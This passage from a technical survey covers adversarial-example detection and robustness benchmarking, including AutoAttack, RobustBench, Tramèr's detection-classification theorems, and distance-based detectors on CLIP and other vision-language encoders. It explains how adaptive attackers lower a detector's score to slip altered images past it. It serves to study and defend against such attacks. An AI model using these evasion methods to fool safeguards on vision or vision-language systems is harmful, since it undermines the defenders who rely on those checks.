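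With a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same true positive rate, there are about 100 false alarms, so about half of the 195 alarms are right and checking them takes a little over three hours. In practice, raising the threshold to get there would usually lower the true positive rate as well. A detector for a service like this therefore needs a test at a very low false positive rate, and AUROC does not provide one. Consider two detectors:

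- Detector A gives 95% of adversarial inputs a higher score than any clean input, and the other 5% a lower score than any clean input.
- Detector B gives 5% of clean inputs a higher score than any adversarial input, and the other 95% a lower score than any adversarial input.

Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.95. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, A detects 95 of the 100 adversarial photographs and B detects none, because the inputs B scores as most suspicious are all clean.

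Detection accuracy, the share of all inputs that a detector labels correctly, is even harder to interpret. A detector that never flagged anything would label about 99.9% of the marketplace's photographs correctly, while the one with 95% true positives and 5% false positives would label about 95% correctly. Lei and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 82.52% on CIFAR-10 over eleven encoders. If half the test inputs were adversarial, that figure could come from a detector with 95% true positives and 30% false positives, or from one with 70% true positives and 5% false positives. The first would flag about 30,000 clean photographs a day at the marketplace.

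### Robust accuracy with rejection

A system with a detector can return a category or reject the input. Write g(x) for its output and ⊥ for a rejection. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines an error rate for such a system, which he uses to prove a link between detection and classification. Subtracting it from one gives robust accuracy with rejection:

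RA⊥(ε) = (1/N) Σ 1{g(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and g(xᵢ + δ) is yᵢ or ⊥ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

Robust accuracy with rejection is the share of pictures for which the system accepts and correctly classifies the unaltered version, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within the budget. Suppose the classifier is right about 94 of 100 unaltered photographs and the detector wrongly rejects four of those, which leaves 90. For 30 of the 90, the attacker finds an altered version that the detector accepts and the classifier gets wrong. The score is then 60%. A system that rejected every input would score zero, because it would also reject the unaltered pictures.

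AUROC can be high even when robust accuracy with rejection is low, because AUROC averages over a fixed set of adversarial inputs, while an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose an attacker makes ten altered versions of every photograph, all of which fool the classifier. The detector scores nine of the ten higher than any clean photograph but accepts the tenth. AUROC is then at least 0.9, but robust accuracy with rejection is zero because the attacker can always use the tenth version.

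AUROC can also understate how well a system works, because it counts every altered picture that the detector misses as a mistake, even if the classifier still gives the right answer. If the detector caught every altered picture that fools the classifier and missed the rest, its AUROC might be mediocre even though no attack would succeed.

Robust accuracy with rejection does not penalize a system for rejecting an altered picture, even one where a phone's software has shifted a few pixels by a single brightness level. A detector that rejected such pictures could score well in the test but be useless at the marketplace. Testers should therefore also report the false positive rate on pictures with ordinary edits, such as recompression and resizing. As with plain robust accuracy, a test can give only an upper bound on robust accuracy with rejection. Here the test uses an attack that tries to fool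 the classifier and get past the detector at the same time.

### AutoAttack

The upper bound is only as good as the attack. PGD has several settings, including the step size and the number of steps, and a researcher who chooses them badly will overestimate the robustness of a defence. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes these choices by running four attacks in a fixed order:

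1. PGD with automatic step sizes, which raises the cross-entropy loss. This is the usual training loss, and it depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct category.
2. PGD with a loss that compares the score of the correct category with that of its strongest rival, relative to the spread among the top scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong answer.
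4. Square, the black-box method that relies on random changes.

Changing the loss matters because some models are so confident that the cross-entropy loss is almost flat around a picture. Its gradient is then too small for a computer to represent accurately, and the attack stalls. The relative loss avoids this problem, since multiplying all the model's scores by 100 leaves it unchanged.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. If the first attack makes the model misclassify 40 of 100 correctly classified pictures, and the others succeed on three, one and none of the rest, the robust accuracy on those 100 pictures is 56%. Croce and colleagues found that AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for almost all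 the defences they examined, sometimes by a wide margin.

### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues built the leaderboard around AutoAttack so researchers could compare defences under the same conditions. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. A separate CIFAR-10 ranking uses ℓ2 with a budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, and other rankings cover common corruptions such as noise, which involve no attacker.

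A classifier must meet three conditions to enter the leaderboard. Its gradients must not be zero in general, which rules out models that round their inputs to coarse levels. It must always give the same answer for the same input, and it must not run an optimisation process while classifying. Defences that break these rules often stop standard attacks without making the model much harder to fool, and testing them properly requires an attack designed for each one. The rules exclude many purification methods, because these often use randomness or an internal optimisation loop. Entries must also assign every picture to one of the dataset's categories, so the leaderboard cannot score a detector that rejects inputs.

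AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness within these rules. For one classifier, the original paper had reported 52.4% robust accuracy and AutoAttack found 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square with 30 restarts rather than once, the figure fell to 7.40%. Square had already done much better on this model than the gradient-based attacks, which should not happen because those attacks have more information. AutoAttack now warns users if Square lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result. The leaderboard also has a column for the best known attack, including adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence.

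In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ on RobustBench included these entries:

| Classifier | Benign accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Training on PGD examples (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Highest-ranked entry from 2021 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| Neural ODE defence (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
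| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Top of the ranking (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

The top-ranked classifier was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the original dataset, but an attacker with full knowledge of it can still fool it on more than a quarter of these tiny images. MeanSparse would be first if the ranking used AutoAttack alone. It adds an operation that interferes with gradients, but attackers got around this by computing gradients through an approximation of that operation. Correcting the Neural ODE defence's score in the same way lowered it by about seven points.

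The task gets harder with more categories. RobustBench's best entry for CIFAR-100 has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% benign accuracy. The newest entries in the CIFAR-10 ranking date from 2024. Progress on this test may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting their models.

Robust classifiers make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures, and papers rarely show how many more. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary models. On ImageNet, the 30 robust models averaged 73.12% benign accuracy, 8.52 points below ordinary models of the same architecture, and 46.69% robust accuracy. The average gap in benign accuracy was 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and 17.47 on CIFAR-100, but more than half of the comparisons on each used a related architecture because Bunzel had no figure for the exact one. With exact matches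 only, the gaps were 7.92 and 13.96 points.

These averages include old and weak defences. The ten most robust ImageNet models averaged 77.94% accuracy on unaltered pictures. If the marketplace lost eight points of accuracy, it would make thousands more wrong decisions a day on ordinary photographs, and it would have to weigh those against perhaps a hundred attacks.

### Why detecting AutoAttack proves little

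Testing a new detector on examples from AutoAttack can give misleading results. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple detectors caught nearly all of AutoAttack's examples at 8/255, and concluded that such attacks would almost never succeed in practice. It also found that AutoAttack, unlike other methods, became less effective as image resolution increased.

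AutoAttack was easy to detect because its four attacks are designed only to change the classifier's answer, not to lower a detector's score. An attacker who expects a detector can use a smaller budget, or add the detector's score to the loss and reduce both together. The critique's conclusion therefore applies to a system that runs a detector against an attacker who ignores it. It does not undermine the leaderboard's ranking of classifiers, since none of them has a detector, but a 99% detection rate on AutoAttack examples is weak evidence that a detector works.

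Tramèr wrote in 2022 that detectors lacked the evaluation guidelines and benchmarks that researchers had developed for robust classifiers. They also lacked an established defence to serve as a baseline, as training on adversarial examples does for classifiers. Claims about new detectors were therefore hard to judge, and later attacks had broken many earlier detectors.

### Benchmarks for shared encoders

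RobustBench ranks finished classifiers, whereas an organisation choosing an encoder wants to know how robust the models built on it will be. That depends on the downstream task, the method of tuning and what the attacker knows, as well as on the encoder itself. The closest counterparts to the leaderboard are individual studies, which vary different parts of this problem:

| Source | Encoders | Downstream tasks | Tuning | Attacker's knowledge | Budget under ℓ∞ | Scores detectors? |
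|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | no shared encoder | three datasets, each with its own classifiers | chosen by each entrant | everything | 8/255 or 4/255 | no |
| Arakelyan and colleagues | 21 | four | head only or full, with a head of one or three layers | from the encoder alone to everything | one setting, value not given | no |
| Zheng and colleagues | three in the main test | ten | full, LoRA or AdaptFormer | the encoder | 10/255 | no |
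| Lei and colleagues | 22, from eleven pre-training methods and two datasets | six | their defence or an undefended baseline | pre-training method and data, or everything | 10/255 | their own only |

Arakelyan and colleagues vary the attacker's knowledge most systematically, and Zheng and colleagues cover the most tasks. Lei and colleagues test many pre-training methods, but only on one small architecture. None of these studies varies all five factors or gives a ranking that an organisation could use to choose an encoder for a new task.

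Numbers in different rows also cannot be compared without checking which attack was used. On CIFAR-10, Lei and colleagues' defence has an average robust accuracy of 78.27% with a budget of 10/255, while the leaderboard's figure, also called robust accuracy, is 73.71% with a smaller budget of 8/255. Lei and colleagues tested against AdvEncoder, the universal perturbation of Zhou and colleagues, and the attacker knew only the encoder's pre-training method and data. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, which has full access to the model and computes a separate change for each picture.

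Detection gets even less attention. Arakelyan and colleagues measured how attacks changed the entropy of a model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many categories. The size of the change depended strongly on the target's dataset and on whether training had changed the whole network. They suggest that larger changes in entropy make adversarial examples easier to detect, but they did not build a detector to test this. Lei and colleagues tested only their own detector. To compare detectors for shared encoders, researchers would need to run several on the same encoders, with the same false positive rate and attacks designed for each detector.

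Arakelyan and colleagues also cite *Battle of the Backbones*, a large comparison of pre-trained models across computer-vision tasks, as evidence that published encoders are accurate and robust. Robustness here can include coping with blur or unusual lighting, and a model that does so may still fail against PGD. The leaderboard ranks models separately on corruptions and attacks for this reason. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) examines whether someone downloading a pre-trained model can choose a robust one without knowing the size and distribution of the downstream data. The studies in the table give some reason to doubt this, since the same encoder can lead to very different error rates on different tasks.

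None of the benchmarks in the table covers vision-language models. A tester could use the same formulas as for a classifier if the model matches pictures to a fixed list of captions. A model that writes its own descriptions is harder to score, because a description can be partly wrong. The tester must first decide which errors count, and the attack success rate depends on that decision.

### Robustness figures on model hubs

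Model hubs do not generally require publishers to measure adversarial robustness, although publishers can report it in the model card. The Model Zoo that Croce and colleagues maintain alongside their leaderboard is an exception. It offers robust classifiers for download, and the leaderboard lists their benign and robust accuracy. Most of them classify the small images in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which limits their use as encoders for ordinary photographs, but some are ImageNet models.

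A card that gave only "robust accuracy 60%" would leave out most of what a downloader needs. To interpret the figure, the marketplace would have to know the norm, the budget, the attack and the task, and whether the test covered the published model or models built on it. The last point matters because Ban and Dong found that the attacks that work best on a published model may not work best on models built on it. A provider could make its figures more useful by also testing a few downstream models, some with a frozen encoder and some with full fine-tuning, and publishing the altered images so that others could repeat the test.

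## Whether detecting adversarial inputs is easier than classifying them

Tramèr proved that, if computing time does not matter, detecting adversarial inputs is easier than classifying them only by a factor of two in the size of the change. For changes of a given size, detection is never harder, because a classifier that withstands every change up to size ε already meets the standard for robust accuracy with rejection, without rejecting anything. Detection looks like the easier task because a detector can reject an altered picture without working out what it shows, while a classifier with a thousand categories has to find the correct one. Tramèr notes that researchers had largely treated detection as easier.

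### Turning a detector into a classifier

Let g be a system that either returns a category or rejects the input. Suppose that it classifies a clean picture x correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Tramèr uses g to build a classifier f that never rejects. Given an input x̂, which may be altered, f works in two steps:

1. Run g on x̂. If g returns a category, return the same one.
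2. If g rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and return g's category for that input. If there is none, guess.

In a small example, the inputs are numbers on a line, with clean inputs at 0 (class A) and 10 (class B). The detector answers A below 3 and B above 7, and rejects everything from 3 to 7. It is robust at ε = 6 because an attacker can move an input from 0 up to at most 6, or from 10 down to at least 4, and the detector rejects both 6 and 4.

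If the attacker moves an input from 0 to 3, a distance of ε/2, the detector rejects it, so f searches from 0 to 6. The detector accepts only the numbers below 3 in that range and labels them A, so f correctly returns A. In the same way, f returns B for an input moved from 10 to 7. For an input at 5, the search runs from 2 to 8 and could find either label, but the theorem does not cover this input because it is more than 3 away from both clean inputs.

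The general proof follows the same lines. The search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts x. If the search finds some other input x′, the triangle inequality (a direct route is never longer than a detour) limits how far x′ can be from x:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Within ε of x, g either rejects an input or classifies it correctly. Since g accepted x′, its label for x′ is correct, and f returns that same label. The robust accuracy of f at ε/2 is therefore at least as high as g's robust accuracy with rejection at ε. Benign accuracy does not fall either, because f returns g's label whenever g accepts the input.

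Tramèr compares detecting and classifying adversarial inputs to detecting and correcting errors in a code. If a sender sends one bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The classifier f is too slow to use on real images, because there are too many possible changes to search, even within half of a budget of 8/255. A gradient method could search some of them, but it might miss the images that the detector accepts.

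Some limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. If no classifier can reach a certain robust accuracy at distance ε, even with unlimited computation, then no detector can reach it at 2ε. Proofs that a robust classifier exists but takes too long to find do not extend to detectors, because the classifier built from a detector is itself slow. For the artificial tasks in those proofs, detection might be much easier than classification.

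### Turning a classifier into a detector

Tramèr also proved the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, he builds a detector that searches all inputs within ε/2 of the one it receives. If the classifier puts any of them in a different category from the received input, the detector rejects the received input. Otherwise it returns the classifier's answer.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε and the detector accepts the altered input with a wrong label. The classifier must then give the same wrong label to everything within ε/2 of the altered input, including the midpoint between the altered input and x. That midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x at ε/2.

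For example, a classifier on the number line might answer A below 5 and B from 5 upwards. With ε/2 = 3, the detector rejects everything from 2 up to, but not including, 8. An attacker who starts at 0 would have to reach 8 to get the answer B, but can move only ε = 6.

Building a detector from a classifier this way lowers benign accuracy. If there is also a clean input of class A at 4, the classifier gets it right, but the detector rejects it because 5 is less than 3 away. The detector correctly accepts a clean input only if the classifier is robust on it, so its benign accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. Taking RobustBench's figures at face value, a detector built from the top classifier in its CIFAR-10 ranking would have 73.71% robust accuracy with rejection at 16/255, but benign accuracy would fall from 93.68% to 73.71%. Of every 100 clean pictures, the detector would reject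 about 20 that the classifier labels correctly.

Tramèr states the reverse theorem for any distance measure, but the proof needs a midpoint. If distance is the number of changed words, a sentence and a version of it with one word changed have no midpoint, so the construction can fail.

### Testing the claims of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the first theorem to check whether published claims about detectors were plausible. If a detector's claimed results imply a classifier far better than any known, either the claim is wrong or the detector's inventors have made an unreported breakthrough in classification.

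He chose 14 detectors whose papers gave enough detail, which ruled out those reporting only an AUROC. Where a paper did not state robust accuracy with rejection, he calculated a lower bound:

robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of adversarial inputs missed + error rate on clean inputs)

For example, one detector from 2021 had a false positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of adversarial inputs and had a 5% error rate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, at an ℓ2 budget of 4. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The true figure may be higher, because the same picture can be counted twice. Tramèr then attacked the most robust published classifiers at an ℓ2 budget of 2, half the detector's. The best one for this comparison kept 10% robust accuracy.

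Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. The two exceptions were the detectors in *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) and *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019). The table compares them with detectors by Ma and Liu, Lee and colleagues, Miller and colleagues, Hendrycks and Gimpel, and Yu and colleagues.

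| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Claimed robust accuracy with rejection | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 96% | 85% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (ℓ2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | 26/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 7% | 5% |
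| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | 2/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 30% | 55% |

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That is fair for most of the twelve, but the margin for Yu and colleagues is only two points. The comparison is also less reliable at large ℓ2 budgets, because RobustBench uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and researchers may have put little effort into classifiers that withstand 1.45 or 2. Some of the ℓ∞ claims still look implausible years later. The results of Lee and colleagues imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, well above what RobustBench's top classifier achieves at the easier budget of 8/255.

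The 2021 detector's paper also made the impossible claim that the detector misses at most 5% of adversarial inputs on handwritten digits at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance between a picture of a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could often swap one genuine picture for another. No detector can catch that swap without also rejecting clean pictures.

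Most of the papers had tested their detectors only on a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as approximations of the worst case. A claim to stop only those attacks could be true without implying anything about classification. Scepticism about broader claims was justified because later attacks broke several of the detectors, and Carlini and Wagner had already defeated all ten detectors they examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

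The two exceptions passed the test because their results were modest, so passing does not show that they are sound. Roth and colleagues add random noise to copies of a picture and check how the classifier's scores change. Their headline results of 99% detection with fewer than 1% false positives would give roughly 94% by Tramèr's formula, so the 66% in his comparison presumably reflects a harder test. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes white-box attacks that exposed flaws in the method, and *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) is also about bypassing it.

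Jha and colleagues hide the parts of a picture that contributed most to the classifier's decision and check whether the decision changes. Their detector's robustness is 30%, while a slow detector built from a known classifier using the reverse theorem would reach 55% at the same budget. The detector of Roth and colleagues is also less robust than its slow equivalent, at 66% compared with 79%.

Results for certified methods, whose robustness figures are proven, closely match the theorem's factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr counts this match as support for his view, though he concedes that the theorem matters less here because unlimited computing power would certainly help with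 certification.

### Attacks without a distance measure

The proof fails for attacks whose size does not obey the triangle inequality, such as the patches of Zhou and colleagues. Suppose a detector handles every patch up to a certain size, and an attacker puts a patch half that size in one corner. The search in Tramèr's construction might add another half-size patch in the opposite corner. Together they alter no more pixels than one full-size patch, but they are not a single patch, so the detector may accept the input and misclassify it. Whether a similar theorem holds for patches is an open problem.

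Other theoretical work on rejection does not limit how much an attacker can change an input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker choose any test inputs, with full knowledge of the system and unlimited computing power. Its algorithm receives labelled training examples and the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs, then decides which test inputs to reject. It guarantees few errors on the test inputs and few rejections of inputs like the training data. The guarantee covers families of classifiers with a limited VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the patterns are that a family can fit. With dimension d and n examples, the error bound shrinks roughly as √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as many examples. For large neural networks, d is so high that the bound is unlikely to be useful. The algorithm also needs to see the test inputs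 first, a requirement that *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes is provably unavoidable. This is a problem for a service that has to answer each upload as it arrives.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) discusses a strategy for inputs that arrive one at a time, which is to answer only when every classifier that fits the examples so far gives the same answer. For example, suppose a learner knows that a threshold on the number line separates A from B, and has seen only that 0 is A and 10 is B. It would answer A up to 0 and B from 10, and abstain in between. This strategy never makes an error if the true classifier is among those considered, but it may abstain often. For some families of classifiers, the number of abstentions on ordinary inputs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. For others,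 no strategy of this kind can guarantee that these abstentions become rare.

### Whether computing power buys robustness

Tramèr's plausibility test assumes that slow robust classifiers are about as hard to build as fast ones. If unlimited computing power made robustness easy, it would not be surprising for a good detector to imply a very robust classifier that is too slow to use.

Tramèr says it is unknown whether robust classification is limited more by data or by computing, but gives reasons to think that data matters more. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that for one artificial task, greater robustness requires more training examples, no matter how much computing is available. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples gives 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is achieving it on new ones. The classifier in Tramèr's construction gets no extra data and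 uses its extra computing only when classifying.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that computing after a question arrives can help the defender. In their artificial task, a correct answer advances a long calculation, and encryption can hide how far along a question is. An attacker feeds a published model its own answers until it fails, then sends an encrypted question from that point, which the model cannot distinguish from an ordinary one. A defender who continues the calculation after receiving the question can still answer it, with about the square root of the computing used in training. The result relies on cryptographic assumptions and on questions with many valid answers, so it does not contradict Tramèr's theorem, which is about classification and small changes to inputs. It does show that the assumption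 behind his test can fail in other settings.

Experimental results are mixed. According to Gluch and colleagues, Zaremba and colleagues found in 2025 that language models often withstand attacks better when they reason longer. Other researchers found that longer reasoning can make models less robust if the attacker sees it, and that it helps mainly when training has already made the model robust. A 2022 study led by Croce tested defences that do extra computing on each input, and none improved on fixed robust models once the attacks took the defence into account. For image classifiers, Tramèr's assumption still looks reasonable.

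### When rejection has a cost

The factor of two depends on treating the rejection of an altered input as free. Older theory charges for every rejection. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, bring that approach to adversarial training with two classes:

expected loss = P(accepted and wrong) + c · P(rejected), with 0 < c < ½

If c were ½ or more, rejecting would be no better than tossing a coin.

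In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) argue that the penalty for rejecting a changed picture should depend on the size of the change. They tested a detector on handwritten digits, allowing changes of up to 0.4 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. It had 75.50% robust accuracy with rejection and rejected only 1.82% of clean pictures. But for 99.30% of the pictures, a change of at most 0.02, about five brightness levels, could make the detector reject them.

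Chen and colleagues therefore count a rejection as an error if the change is no larger than αε, where α is between 0 and 1. For two classes, they show that a classifier robust at

ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2

is enough to build a detector that meets this stricter standard at ε. With α = 0 this is Tramèr's reverse theorem. With α = ½, the classifier has to be robust at three quarters of the budget, and with α = 1 at the whole budget, so the detector's advantage disappears. They also prove that no general construction can do better.

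On the line, with ε = 6 and α = ½, the system must correctly classify inputs changed by up to 3 and may reject those changed by more. The classifier with its threshold at 5 can do this if the detector rejects only inputs within 1.5 of the threshold. The system then classifies an input moved from 0 to 3 as A and rejects one moved from 0 to 6.

Chen and colleagues also built a version of the reverse construction that is fast enough to run. It replaces the exhaustive search with ten steps of PGD and rejects the picture if the predicted category changes. Tramèr's construction would search four brightness levels in each direction for a budget of 8/255, but Chen and colleagues searched only about 1.4 levels, to keep rejections to roughly 5% of the clean pictures that the classifier gets right. On CIFAR-10, under attacks designed for the defence, robust accuracy with rejection was 56.7%, compared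 with 50.0% when the same kind of classifier rejected pictures on which it had low confidence.

### A detector that the attacker does not know about

A marketplace might want to stop only sellers who have downloaded its encoder and don't know that it uses a detector. Such a seller tries only a few of the changes that the budget allows. The detector could reject all of those but accept other changes that fool the classifier, and Tramèr's search might find these. A 99% detection rate against this seller therefore does not imply a robust classifier, and the theorem is no reason to doubt that rate.

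The theorem suggests that such a rate depends on the seller not knowing how to evade the detector. If the detector did equally well against every change within a budget of 8/255, with few errors on clean pictures, that would imply a classifier far better than any known. Changes that get past both the detector and the classifier therefore probably exist, and the marketplace relies on sellers not finding them. A seller who can upload many variants might find one without learning how the detector works, a possibility that *Beware the Black-Box* raises about the detector of Roth and colleagues.

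Cryptographers prefer to assume that an attacker knows the method and lacks only a secret key, because a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked method. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) applies this principle to classifiers and reports that the resulting system withstood well-known attacks in black-box and grey-box tests.

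Gluch and colleagues also give the defender a secret. Their attacker sees the classifier and the rule for flagging inputs, but not a private string that the rule uses, and may send any inputs at all. They prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of two things:

- an attack that works, largely undetected, against every defender with less than about the square root of the attacker's computing resources
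- a defence that works against every attacker with less than about the square root of the defender's

The standard for a working defence is weak. The defence must either answer most of the attacker's inputs correctly or flag them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs. In one numerical example, the guaranteed difference in rates is only 0.1 percentage points. Over a very large number of uploads, that difference might reveal that an attack is under way, but it would not identify the altered pictures.

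## Detectors that examine one input at a time

Most detectors judge each input separately, using one of two kinds of evidence. Some measure how far the encoder's features lie from those of clean inputs, since an attack usually has to move the features to change the prediction. Others alter the image slightly, or ask the model an extra question, and check whether the model responds as it does for clean images. Nearly all the recent work concerns images, and much of it uses CLIP, a family of published vision-language encoders that produce similar features for an image and a matching caption.

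### Four measures of distance

Let z = E(x) be the features of an incoming picture. The detector compares them with the features of clean reference pictures, and rⱼ is the distance from z to the j-th nearest of these. The simplest measure, k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) distance, averages the k smallest distances:

kNN(z) = (1/k) Σ rⱼ

With k = 3 and neighbours at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the score is 0.3. A high score means no reference picture has similar features.

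Mahalanobis distance takes account of how clean features vary:

M(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here μ is the average of the clean features, and C is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose an encoder has two features. On clean pictures, each has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. A picture with features (6, 6) and a picture with features (6, 4) are both 1.41 from the mean in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis distances differ:

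- for (6, 6), M² = (1 + 1 − 1.6) / 0.36 = 1.11, so M = 1.05
- for (6, 4), M² = (1 + 1 + 1.6) / 0.36 = 10, so M = 3.16

A detector with a threshold of 3 would flag only (6, 4), which breaks the usual pattern. An attacker who knows μ and C could move the features to (7, 7). Its straight-line distance from the mean is twice that of (6, 4), but its Mahalanobis distance is only 2.11.

Kernel density estimation (KDE) measures how crowded the clean data is around z:

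density(z) = (1/n) Σ K(z − zⱼ)

The kernel K is highest at zero and falls with distance. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.1, a reference picture at distance 0.1 adds about 61% as much as one at distance zero, and a picture at 0.3 adds about 1%. An input is suspicious if these contributions add up to a low density.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates in how many directions the data spreads around a point. If the data lies along a line, doubling the search radius roughly doubles the number of neighbours, and if it lies on a flat surface, the number quadruples. The estimate uses the ratios between the neighbours' distances, where rₖ is the largest:

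LID(z) = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rⱼ / rₖ)]

An image whose nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 has a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.4, while one whose neighbours are at 0.8, 0.9 and 1 has an LID of 9.1. Adversarial images tend to have a higher LID because an image pushed away from the clean data is about equally far from all its nearest clean neighbours.

All four measures need clean reference pictures and access to an encoder's features. A defender can set the threshold from clean pictures alone by choosing what share of them to flag. Some versions also use adversarial examples for tuning, and may then fail on other attacks. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested a Mahalanobis detector on a convolutional classifier. When the detector was tuned for PGD, its AUROC against PGD was 0.92. In a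 version that assumed no knowledge of the attack, AUROC was 0.13, so the detector usually rated adversarial pictures as less suspicious than clean ones. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also reported weak results against PGD on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with an AUROC of 0.54 for k-NN distance and 0.61 to 0.68 for LID.

### Distances in vision-language encoders

These measures work much better on vision-language encoders, at least against an attacker who ignores them. According to *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), GAD-VLP, a 2025 method, applies all four to features from the image encoder or from a joint encoder that combines image and text. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind GAD-VLP, adds a theory and further tests.

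For CLIP, GeoDetect compares each incoming picture with 128 randomly chosen clean pictures. It computes k-NN distance, Mahalanobis distance and density from the image encoder's output. It also computes LID at several layers and passes the LID values to a small classifier. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues set thresholds and trained this classifier on 80% of a mixed set of clean and adversarial pictures, then tested on the other 20%.

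They observe that the features of vision-language encoders vary widely in a few directions and very little in the rest. In theory, clean features should therefore lie near a thin surface in feature space, and an attack should push them off it. To test this, they rebuilt CLIP features using only the ten directions in which clean features vary most, and found larger errors for adversarial images than for clean ones.

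They also state, as a theorem, that if clean features lie within α of the surface and adversarial features lie at least γ away from it, with γ > 3α, then an adversarial picture is on average farther than a clean one from a random clean picture. These conditions alone do not guarantee that. A clean picture can lie on the surface near its edge, far from most other clean pictures, while an adversarial picture lies just above the middle, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

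Detection on CLIP was nearly perfect when the attack targeted the image encoder with a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet with a convolutional version of CLIP, k-NN distance had an AUROC of 0.997. With thresholds set to catch 95% of adversarial images, k-NN distance flagged 1.62% of clean images and Mahalanobis distance flagged 9.32%.

Detection was less reliable on ALBEF and TCL, two models with a joint encoder. When the attack targeted ALBEF's joint features, k-NN distance had an AUROC of 0.52 on ImageNet and flagged 93.61% of clean pictures at the same detection rate. For TCL, its AUROC was about 0.33 on a picture-caption matching task. The altered pictures usually lay closer to the clean data than the clean ones did, contrary to the theorem's prediction. LID had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.85 on that task, probably because it also used the joint features.

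Hasanebrahimi and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew how the detector worked. At each step, the attacker tried to move the features while keeping the detector's score low. The attacker did not have the detector's reference pictures and used others instead. On the matching task, the AUROC of k-NN distance on CLIP fell from about 1 to between 0.60 and 0.74. On ALBEF, it fell to about 0.5, no better than chance, with one of the two datasets.

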